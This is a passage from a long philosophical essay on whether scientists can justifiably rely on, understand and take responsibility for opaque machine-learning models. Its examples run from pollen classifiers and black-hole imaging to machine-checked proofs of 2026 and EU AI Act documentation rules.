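A biologist studying Lake Superior will probably use a climate model without knowing how it works, and few people would object, because the modellers understand much of it. If she used a trained network instead, perhaps nobody could say how it turns inputs into outputs. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists should believe such a network's results and whether believing them is enough.

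### Reliability without transparency

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended computational reliabilism, the view that scientists can be justified in relying on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. Durán extends the view to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency* (2026). He defines a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time, and holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated it. The person doesn't need to know what happens inside the system.

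Durán compares this with the way biologists rely on a microscope. They trust what they see partly because its makers applied the laws of optics, but also because they know how to use it and have colleagues who can dispute their observations. He sorts the evidence that a network is reliable into three groups: its technical performance, such as accuracy on new cases; the science behind it, including the theories and expert judgement that went into it; and how other scientists receive its outputs after debating them.

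One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible drugs. Early in the pandemic, researchers used it to pick out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Another scientist, Favalli, warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted the warning and limited their claim, and further laboratory tests supported them. In Durán's view, this public argument helped justify believing the output.

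His other main example had a high score but no such support. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954, which is the chance that it correctly ranks a pair of photographs, one from each group. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%. That test showed that the real labels correlated with something in the photographs, but it could not show that this was criminality.

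Durán argues that looking inside the network would not have justified its classifications either. Even if Wu and Zhang had listed every facial measurement it used, they would have had no reason, from psychology or the study of crime, to think that these measurements mark a criminal. He is right that such a list can't establish the claim, but it could have refuted it. If the list had shown that the network relied on people's collars, anyone could have rejected the claim without a theory of crime.

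We also can't tell much from a high score until we know where people will use the system. Suppose a face classifier correctly classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police try it on a town of 100,000 people, 1,000 of them criminals. It flags 950 criminals and 4,950 others, so about five out of six people it flags are innocent. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best.

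For this reason he defines reliability by how well a system would do over an appropriate range of cases. Its past results are only evidence of reliability, though they can be strong evidence. If the pollen network has identified 300 out of 300 grains correctly, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a network with a 1% error rate would identify 300 grains without a mistake only about 5% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the next grains will be like the first 300.

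A case that Durán himself discusses shows how a record of accurate predictions can mislead. Caruana and others studied a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger, and it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was accurate for the patients in the data, apparently because hospitals gave people with asthma extra care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the care that made the predictions accurate. Durán can fairly reply that doctors' objections are part of his third group of evidence, but the doctors could object only because someone had found out how the model treated asthma. No one would have needed to read the model's weights to find this out, since anyone can enter the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compare the results.

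Humphreys raised the related problem that a system can be right nearly always and still make rare errors that do great harm. Average accuracy over many cases hides these errors. A few bizarre errors are more tolerable when a museum classifies pollen than when a hospital makes decisions about patients.

### When nobody can check the answer

All this evidence is easiest to get when people can compare outputs with the truth, but Durán admits that scientists often can't directly observe the things they study. A specialist can check how the museum's network identified a pollen grain from 6,000-year-old mud, but nobody can survey the forest that the grain came from. The best the museum can do is compare pollen from the newest mud with the trees that grow around the lake today, then assume that the relation was the same in the past.

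Astronomers who make images of black holes have even less to compare their results with. In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration published the first image of a black hole's shadow, a dark patch inside a bright ring. The data came from radio telescopes at only a few sites and had large gaps, so many different images would have fitted them. The software had to choose among these images using assumptions about what an image should look like. The collaboration therefore had four teams make images without seeing one another's work. It also tested its methods on artificial data from known shapes, including a disc with no hole in it. If a method had drawn a ring from the disc data, the astronomers would have had good reason to distrust the ring around the black hole.

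These methods were not trained networks, but a trained network would have the same problem in a worse form. Suppose astronomers trained one on thousands of simulated black holes, nearly all with rings. It might fill gaps in the data with a ring because its training images had one there. The astronomers would not discover this by testing it on more simulations of the same kind, or by checking that it agreed with a second network trained on the same simulations. They would have to test both networks on objects without rings, and they could include only the kinds of objects that somebody had thought of.

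When no more direct checks are available, a reliabilist has to rely more on Durán's other two groups of evidence, the fit with established theory and the judgement of other scientists. This works well for results that scientists partly expected. A surprising result gets the least support because it fits established theory badly, although support would be most useful for such a result.

Other instruments have this problem too. People who doubted what Galileo's telescope showed in the sky could first point it at ships and buildings, then go closer to check the details. But to believe what it showed near Jupiter, they also had to assume that light from the sky passes through lenses in the same way as light from a ship. They needed to know something about how telescopes work to judge whether one that was accurate on Earth would also be accurate for the sky. With an opaque network, it is much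 harder to know which differences between old and new cases matter, such as whether replacing a camera would be harmless or make every count wrong.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, remarks that nobody has yet shown why we should think networks are reliable without appealing to their internal logic or merely to their past accuracy. Durán's list is an attempt to do this, since it includes theory and scientific debate, which are neither internal logic nor past accuracy. But he acknowledges that he doesn't say how to weigh the items or what to do when they conflict. His view is most convincing where scientists can keep checking a system on cases like those they care about.

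### Is the missing link outside the model?

The botanist could justifiably believe his network's classifications of the two spruces and still understand very little about them. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that this lack of understanding usually results from link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject, rather than from the model's opacity.

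She starts with a model that is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling wondered whether neighbourhoods could become segregated without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin with eight neighbours stayed where it was when five of them were of the other kind.

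People can learn from the model without following every coin, and it doesn't matter whether they use coins or a computer. At first, however, the model showed only how segregation could arise. According to Sullivan, it could not help anyone understand real cities until the early 1990s, when researchers found limited evidence that such preferences influence where people live.

She then compares three neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque. Deep Patient, built at Mount Sinai in New York, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people. In tests, it predicted which of 78 conditions a patient would develop better than competing models did, even for schizophrenia. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. If so, the network was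 relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient can show that disease is predictable from records and suggest patterns worth studying, but cannot yet explain why people fall ill.

The second network distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and its makers say it does so better than dermatologists. Doctors already have a great deal of evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors and patients understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which most of its training photographs showed.

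The third, by Wang and Kosinski, guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five pictures of each person, its AUC was 91% for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that exposure to hormones before birth affects both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features the network used came from grooming or from how people pose for dating profiles, which hormones before birth don't explain. Despite its high score, the network gives almost no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

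Since the three networks are equally opaque but offer different amounts of understanding, Sullivan infers that something other than opacity makes the difference. The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show that insight into the model doesn't. Similarly, if three plants get the same poor light and the one with the most water grows best, we can't conclude that plants don't need light.

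The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that understanding a phenomenon through a model requires a better grasp of the model than Sullivan thinks. For example, doctors already understood most of what the melanoma network helps them understand. Suppose it has also discovered a new visual sign of melanoma. The link between a mole's appearance and cancer is as well supported as ever, but doctors know no more about melanoma than before until somebody finds out what the sign is. In Schelling's model, the hidden part is the path of each coin, and everyone knows the rule that explains the result, whereas nobody knows the rule the network uses.

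Sullivan agrees that people could learn next to nothing from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs, but replies that they know more than this about a neural network. They know how they trained it, and they can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. Such a map can show, for example, that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

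This reply is a partial concession to her critics, because scientists have to find out roughly what a network responds to before they can look for evidence that it has to do with wolves. In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan accepts that opacity causes an internal problem as well as an external one, since people must also verify that the patterns they extract from a model accurately reflect how it works. She adds that they need more evidence of both kinds when a mistake would do more harm. People have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, so scientists should demand more evidence before accepting another such theory than before accepting a claim about moles.

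The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much "understanding" should cover. From tests on fresh grains, the botanist could learn that the two spruces differ, but not how. He understands something new about spruces if knowing that the grains differ is enough. But if he must also be able to predict which grains the network will assign to which species, as de Regt's idea of intelligibility would suggest, the link is not enough.

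### Suggesting an idea and supporting it

Duede thinks philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook how scientists use networks. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream doesn't need to explain the dream if her experiment works. Likewise, a network's opacity does no harm if scientists use the network to find a hypothesis and then support that hypothesis by other means.

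His clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians can describe a knot by geometric measurements, such as the volume of the space around it, or by algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two were connected but didn't know how. In 2021 a group trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. Its predictions were right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that the two were connected.

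The group then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error, and three inputs stood out. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. Their first guess failed on some specially constructed knots. They corrected it and proved that for any knot of the type they studied

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³

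where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj measures how much room there is at the tightest point of the space, and c is a constant. The proof doesn't mention the network. Anyone who can follow it has all the justification there is, and would have just as much if the network had been right by luck.

In Duede's second case, seismologists wanted to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. The best theory had an AUC of 0.583, hardly better than guessing, while a neural network had an AUC of 0.85. The researchers compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. Duede holds that the improved theory can be justified without relying on the network, because it fits basic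 physics and predicts better than the old one.

This case is less clear-cut than the knot case. The researchers chose the three quantities because they matched the network's predictions. If the network had learned a flaw in the records, such as more aftershocks being recorded in regions with more instruments, the quantities might match that flaw too, and a test on the same records would seem to confirm them. Duede does require scientists to justify a hypothesis by means other than those that produced it. In an empirical science, those means should include new data as well as a new theory.

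Even a network that only makes suggestions influences what scientists find out. Scientists have limited time, so they may never test an idea that the network ranks low. This is a reason to care about how the network works, although it doesn't make the ideas they do test any less justified.

Duede is much stricter when scientists treat an output as a finding, as in protein folding, where many predicted structures are themselves the result. He says people will mostly need access to the network's logic in such cases, because past accuracy usually falls short of what a discipline demands. He and Durán disagree directly here, and the tests of AlphaFold2 suggest that each is partly right. Its record is good evidence of its accuracy on proteins like those in the tests, but not on proteins that switch folds. Researchers discovered that limit by comparing predictions with known structures and training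 data, without understanding the weights.

### Who answers for the tool?

Scientists also rely on one another's results, usually without repeating the work. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque networks don't fit the best account of why this is acceptable. On that account, which goes back to the philosopher John Hardwig, no member of a large research team can check everything the others have done, so the members have to trust one another.

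Trust in this sense is more than reliance. A climber whose rope breaks may be disappointed, but a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted her, and they can hold her responsible. Training, peer review and the duty to keep records give scientists reasons to trust each other and ways to find out when they shouldn't have.

A biologist who uses a new microscope trusts people who know how it works and can answer for it, just as a person who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers. Koskinen argues that nobody can answer for an opaque network in this way, because nobody fully grasps how it works. Designing an instrument can also involve decisions about values, such as which kinds of error are acceptable, and in a trained network perhaps nobody made those decisions knowingly.

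She illustrates the danger with an experiment by Brown and others, who designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone can print. When they put it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else was there. A scientist would notice if her software called a seagull a toaster, but she might miss an equally bad mistake that looked plausible.

Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and her network could count as a single agent, much as a person and her notebook might, so that the scientist would answer for both. But if a colleague challenged a result, the scientist could not show how the network had reached it. Koskinen thinks computational reliabilism doesn't help either, because it describes well how scientists rely on these tools but leaves out responsibility. She concludes that nobody has explained how using opaque networks fits with the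 trust that science needs, but not that scientists should stop using them.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much of a responsible person. Parents can't fully explain why their three-year-old does what he does, yet they are responsible for the damage he causes. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, nobody could take responsibility for a scientist's work, not even the scientist herself. Peters proposes that someone can take responsibility for a tool if she can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also worries that companies could use Koskinen's standard as an excuse, by saying that nobody can be responsible for a system that nobody understands.

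Peters is right that complete understanding is too high a standard, but the example of the child is weaker than it looks. Although a father who pays for a broken window has taken responsibility for the damage, this gives nobody a reason to believe his son's account of how it broke. Scientists who rely on a network need someone who can vouch for the truth of a result, and a person willing to pay for mistakes may not be able to do that.

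The comparison with researchers is better, but Koskinen had partly anticipated it. A mathematician's colleagues can check her written proof without knowing how she found it. When a network classifies a grain, there may be no comparable argument to write down. Peters answers that researchers, too, often give reasons they made up afterwards, and that people can produce similar explanations for a network. This is true, but both kinds of explanation need testing. A researcher's colleagues can test her reasons without knowing whether those reasons convinced her. An explanation of a network's classification supports that classification in the same way only if it points to something people can check in the grain.

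Peters's own standard also depends on checking. A person can monitor and control a network only if she can tell when it goes wrong, which was the problem in the examples of the ancient forest and the black hole. Someone also has to be there to do the checking. The developer of the pollen network could once have met Peters's standard, but she is gone. A curator could take over if she had slides with known answers and tested the network on them after every change of camera. Without such slides, the curator could promise to take responsibility for the network but could not fulfill that responsibility.

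Peters wants individuals to share the burden with the wider community of developers and scientists, who should agree on rules for recording why they designed a system as they did, how they tested it and why they think it suits its task. He also points out that many machine-learning models aren't opaque. When the data are meaningful measurements, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones, and then there is little reason to accept opacity. The advice to use simple models would help someone working with tables of patients' blood tests more than someone working with photographs of pollen.

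### How much control do scientists keep?

Ratti treats control over machine learning as a matter of degree and names two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, a tool must work in a way that conforms to the standards of the field. Under the tracing condition, at least one scientist must be able to use those standards to follow how the tool reached its result. The usual laboratory method for copying DNA meets both conditions, because biologists can compare each step with accepted benchmarks and explain how the final result came about. A network that detects cancer from a non-medical mark on the scans fails the tracking condition, even if its results are accurate.

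Humphreys thought that machine learning would push people away from the centre of science. Ratti replies that people still make most of the decisions that shape a system, including what data to collect and what to count as success. For example, two networks might examine scans from 100 patients with tumours and many more without. One flags 95 of the tumours and 60 healthy people, while the other flags 80 tumours and 5 healthy people. Which network is better depends on whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to frighten a healthy person, and doctors can decide that without knowing anything about the weights.

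These decisions give scientists real but partial control, which is all Ratti claims. The pollen developer chose her photographs, species and measure of success, but her network may still have learned to rely on the pink stain.

He also describes how the choice of model can shape a laboratory's aims. In cancer research, opaque models are better at sorting tumours into types than at explaining the disease. A laboratory that adopts these models will tend to ask the questions they can help answer, and may come to value prediction above explanation without ever deciding to. Some founders of machine learning openly put prediction first, including the statistician Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent a widely used method. Breiman contrasted methods that give a simple picture of how inputs affect an outcome with methods designed only to predict it well.

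Much of the dispute about opacity is about whether science aims only at correct outputs or also at explanations people can use. If correct outputs are the only aim, Durán's reliabilism covers nearly everything a scientist needs, and the remaining problem is how to check the outputs. If science also aims at explanations, then Räz and Beisbart are right that someone has to understand what the model has found. A doctor choosing between two existing drugs may need only the correct tumour type, but a chemist trying to invent a third drug has to know what has gone wrong in the cell, and she can't learn that from the name of the type.

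## What happens when later scientists inherit results they cannot follow?

Mathematicians can use a result without following it, like the doctor who needs only the correct tumour type, and they have argued for decades about whether that is enough. Mathematics is a useful test case because mathematicians can often establish that a result is correct even when nobody understands it.

### How a theorem outlives its discoverer

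In 1936 the philosopher Edmund Husserl wrote "The Origin of Geometry", an essay about how an insight in one person's mind becomes something that people can use thousands of years later. Jacques Derrida translated it into French and added a long introduction in *Edmund Husserl's Origin of Geometry* (1962).

One of Husserl's examples is the Pythagorean theorem. He points out that it is the same theorem however often, and in whatever language, people state it. At first only its discoverer knew it, but he could lead other people to the same insight by talking to them. Once someone wrote it down, the theorem could last through periods when nobody was thinking about it.

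People can accept a written sentence without repeating the thinking that produced it. Husserl calls the meaning of a sentence accepted this way *sedimented*. A reader *reactivates* the meaning when she repeats that thinking and sees for herself that the sentence is true.

Suppose a carpenter needs a brace across a square corner, from a point 3 feet along one beam to a point 4 feet along the other. He adds 9 and 16, takes the square root and cuts the brace to 5 feet. He may have no idea why this works. To reactivate the Pythagorean theorem, he could draw a square with sides of 7 and put a copy of his triangle in each corner, so that the four long sides enclose a tilted square. Each triangle has an area of 6, so the four cover 24 of the 49 and leave 25 for the tilted square. If he then slides the triangles together into two rectangles, they leave a 3 by 3 square and a 4 by 4 square uncovered.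 The uncovered area can't have changed, so 9 + 16 must equal 25, and he can see that the same would happen with any right-angled triangle.

Husserl thought the carpenter would also have to recover how people who knew only roughly straight edges came to think of perfectly straight lines. In his view, textbooks skip this and teach pupils to handle ready-made concepts by strict rules. Hardly anyone notices the loss because applied geometry works so well. Mathematicians can go on deducing correct new theorems for centuries after they have lost the ability to reactivate the old ones, and Husserl believed this had already happened.

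Taken literally, Husserl's standard would halt mathematics. He says himself that geometers could make no progress if they had to go back to the first premises each time they returned to work after a rest. No person or community could retrace the entire chain. He also makes a more practical request, that scientists express each result so clearly that others can reactivate it. On that reading, someone should be able to retrace any step that comes into doubt, without anyone having to retrace them all.

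### Can anyone reactivate a set of weights?

Husserl died in 1938, so applying his terms to neural networks is an inference. His account assumes that every inherited sentence goes back to an insight somebody once had. Good notes would let a later user reactivate the pollen developer's reasons for her choices, but the weights contain no earlier insight to recover, because nobody ever had a theory of them.

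People can still come to understand a network that no one has understood before, as Nanda and colleagues did with one that adds numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle. But they could recognise its method partly because mathematicians had long known the trigonometry.

Husserl also describes combinations of ideas that seem to make sense until someone tries to think them through and can do so only for the separate parts. Similarly, a person can follow each multiplication in the pollen network but not all of them together. Husserl took this kind of failure as a sign that the combination had no valid meaning. That conclusion would be wrong for a network, which may classify pollen correctly for a reason nobody has found yet.

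### Have scientists always worked this way?

The sociologist Bruno Latour observed in *Pandora's Hope* (1999) that successful science and technology make the work behind them invisible, which he called blackboxing. When a machine runs well or scientists have settled a fact, people attend only to what goes in and what comes out. For example, a lecturer hardly notices an overhead projector until it breaks down. When repairers open it, they expose the many parts that people made and assembled into one object.

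Latour's observation supports an objection to Husserl. Scientists have always relied on results they never derived, and they would get little done otherwise. A biologist who uses a standard statistical test usually can't prove the theorem behind it, and that doesn't make her work worse.

The usual answer is that in an ordinary division of labour some living expert can follow each step, which is much like Koskinen's point about microscopes. If this is what makes inherited results acceptable, results that no expert can follow are a new problem.

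Mathematicians trusted the classification of finite simple groups even though, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood the proof. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the proof that mathematicians have found all of them takes up tens of thousands of pages. Different people had written and understood different parts, so a mathematician with a question could usually find someone to ask. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had translated the whole proof into a form that a computer can check. It reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, so the trust had been justified.

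Inherited results can also mislead people when experts wrote them and living experts can follow each step, if nobody checks those steps. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, publicised an argument that a certain mathematical object exists. Quanta Magazine suggests that others had struggled to find it partly because an influential 1996 paper said it couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

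### A proof with too many cases to read

Mathematicians first had a serious dispute about this in the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. So the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain such a country. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements and showed, largely by hand, that the map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that, for a similar reason, the map couldn't contain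 any of them. Some of these checks were far too long for a person to do.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what counts as a proof. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, meaning that she can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody could do this with the computer's part, so people believed it because of evidence that the machine was reliable, much as they believe the result of an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who had a genius called Simon among them. At first they could follow his proofs, but later they accepted whatever he announced and wrote "Simon says" in place of the argument.

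Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. Other critics pointed out that people make mistakes, so trust in long hand calculations also rests on experience. Axiom's 96 errors support this point. The comparison with Simon is also too harsh, because people wrote the program and knew what it checked in each case and why passing was enough. In the 1990s another team reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which software checked every step. Few people now doubt the theorem, but no one has found a proof short enough to read.

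In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields Medal-winning mathematician William Thurston interpreted the controversy as a sign that people wanted to understand why the theorem is true as well as know that it is. He thought doubt had never been the main issue. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, an article in The New Indian Express, quotes him as saying that mathematicians succeed if they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics, and that the number of theorems does not measure this.

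Thurston had a personal reason for this view. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon began leaving the subject, although plenty remained to be done. Thurston came to think that he had published results without passing on the way of thinking that led to them, and in his later work he put much more effort into teaching the background. This is one man's account of why a field emptied, but it suggests that correct results can be hard to inherit even when their author fully understands them.

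### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About a third of the results came with formal proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts. None of the three had a formal proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

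Some of the manuscripts were very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. The colleague said he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

The formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the basic rules of logic and earlier steps. Programmers have written several independent versions of the kernel, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all. A proof that passes this check is much stronger evidence than Tymoczko's "computer says", because the check doesn't rely on the proof's author being reliable.

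People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if someone declares the numbers to be natural numbers, which can't be negative. A careless author could therefore prove a true statement that isn't the theorem she intended.

The readable paper may also differ from the proof that the computer checked. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published both a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who had studied the paper for a month were not learning how the verified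 proof works.

### Seventeen million lines

The most extreme case came on November 20, when Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. Reading the code at one line per second, day and night, would take 197 days.

The next day, two independent groups of Lean specialists declared full confidence in the proof after using several checkers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Four days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that no outsider had yet reported confirming that the code states the right problem. But the specialists had explicitly called it a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they had presumably looked at the statement.

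Alpöge understands part of the argument. He chose the approach, starting from a simpler version of the problem that he already knew how to handle. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote that his summary of them "might make zero sense". His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he dismissed it as slop. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

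Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have published the proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he welcomed the result in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), saying, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf.

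On the same day, another mathematician announced a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the hypothesis for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, his former adviser, found no major gaps in it, but Masullo said it was not ready for submission, and Calegari had doubts. Readers can be sure that Alpöge's proof works, but not yet that Masullo's does. However, they can ask Masullo what any step in his proof is for, which they can't do with Alpöge's.

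### Can people catch up?

People have already come to understand some machine-written proofs. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and specialists worked out its argument within about two weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes the proof as a surprising combination of known ideas. Two of the mathematicians who explained it, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had developed some of the techniques it uses, and people had edited one version to make it more readable. Earlier, in May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and mathematicians improved on its result considerably within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

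These successes are good evidence that people can sometimes follow what a model has proved. But they are the easier cases, since experts had already thought of many of the ideas. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, is in a different position with OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, Kim said the result had removed technical difficulties from his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. It also had not yet passed verification. Kim is much like the carpenter, except that the carpenter could ask someone who knows why his formula works.

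The table compares the proofs by what people knew about them at the end of November 2026.

| Result | Do people know the overall argument? | Have people followed every step? | Main reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean theorem | yes | yes, millions have | anyone can check it |
| Finite simple groups | yes | yes, but different people for different parts | experts' work, now also a formal proof |
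| Four-colour theorem | yes | no, a computer did the longest checks | repeated and formal checks |
| Weaker Riemann result | yes | specialists were working through it | their reading |
| Riemann hypothesis | in part | no | Lean |

Unlike the Riemann proof, the classification of finite simple groups has a living expert for each step. This difference doesn't cleanly divide old mathematics from machine-written mathematics, because nobody had followed every step of the four-colour proof either. The bigger change is that Appel and Haken knew why their computer's checks were enough, whereas Alpöge can't yet fully explain how the main argument works.

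This may be temporary, since a better proof has often followed a clumsy first one. Alpöge predicts that others will simplify the proof enormously, in a letter that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, argued in a lecture in the summer of 2026 that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof for them. He has since compared the Riemann result to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express, because people got the answer and learned almost nothing from it. Thurston's experience with foliations gives some reason to worry that young mathematicians may not choose to spend years on a problem that a machine has already solved. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture gives reason for hope, because people took up the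 subject again at once.

Models can also help people digest proofs, and someone who wants to simplify the Riemann proof can use Lean to check that the shorter version is still valid. Lean can do this because mathematicians can state exactly what has to follow from what. The museum has no such check for its pollen network, because nobody can state as exactly what makes a grain in a photograph alder.

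## What do transparency rules require developers to record, and does it suffice?

Without such a check, the museum depends on whatever the developer recorded about her network, and she didn't have to record anything. Makers of credit-scoring programs, medical devices and large language models must keep such records, or soon will have to. These rules are meant mostly for inspectors and customers. A scientist who wants to rebuild or explain a model ten years later needs some of the same information but usually has no right to see it.

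### A yardstick from the archives

Archivists have long had to plan for readers who can't ask the author anything. Space agencies, which keep measurements from missions that ended decades ago, developed an archive model called the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), now the international standard ISO 14721. An archive that follows it names the group of people it serves and makes sure they can understand each record without help from the experts who produced it.

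Suppose an archive receives the pollen network's weights as a file of 80 million bytes. A programmer can't use it until she knows that every four bytes make one number, which layer each number belongs to, how to scale the photographs and which output means alder. OAIS calls this *representation information*, and the archive has to keep adding it until its readers can understand the rest from what they already know. It can stop sooner for programmers than for curators, who would also need an explanation of what a layer is or a program that runs by itself. How much information is enough therefore depends on the reader, as opacity does in Humphreys's definition.

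People can't hand over knowledge they never had, such as the rule the pollen network uses to recognise alder. OAIS is therefore a good standard for judging records of a model's design and training history, but not for judging whether the model itself is intelligible.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the most detailed duties, which apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk. One group of these systems, listed in Annex III, includes programs that screen job applicants or score people's credit. SmartCredit, the invented program that lost Lucie her mortgage, would belong to this group. A second group consists of AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

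Under Article 11, SmartCredit's provider (the company that develops and sells it) must write technical documentation before the first sale and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists the required contents, which include the system's general logic, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements. The provider must also describe where the training data came from and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them. If the pollen developer had written such a file, the museum could look up why she merged two willows and where the pink slides came from. Parnas and Clements thought it essential to list the rejected alternatives as well. *Annex 4* does not require this, though it is hard to explain a choice without mentioning some of them.

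The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It describes the documentation as a way for national authorities and certification bodies to assess whether a system complies. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the authorities when their work requires it, but neither Lucie nor a scientist has access to it.

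Article 13 entitles the bank to a shorter document, the instructions for use, which covers the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how to interpret its output. For most systems listed in Annex III, the provider must also put these instructions in a public database. A customer can learn from them how to use SmartCredit and when to distrust it, but not why its makers built it as they did.

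Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. If the provider goes bankrupt before then, its member state decides how the authorities can still get the documentation. A bank that still uses SmartCredit in the eleventh year may find that the provider has thrown everything away. The duty covers documents such as test reports and certificates, but not the weights, training data or checkpoints.

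### Which systems escape

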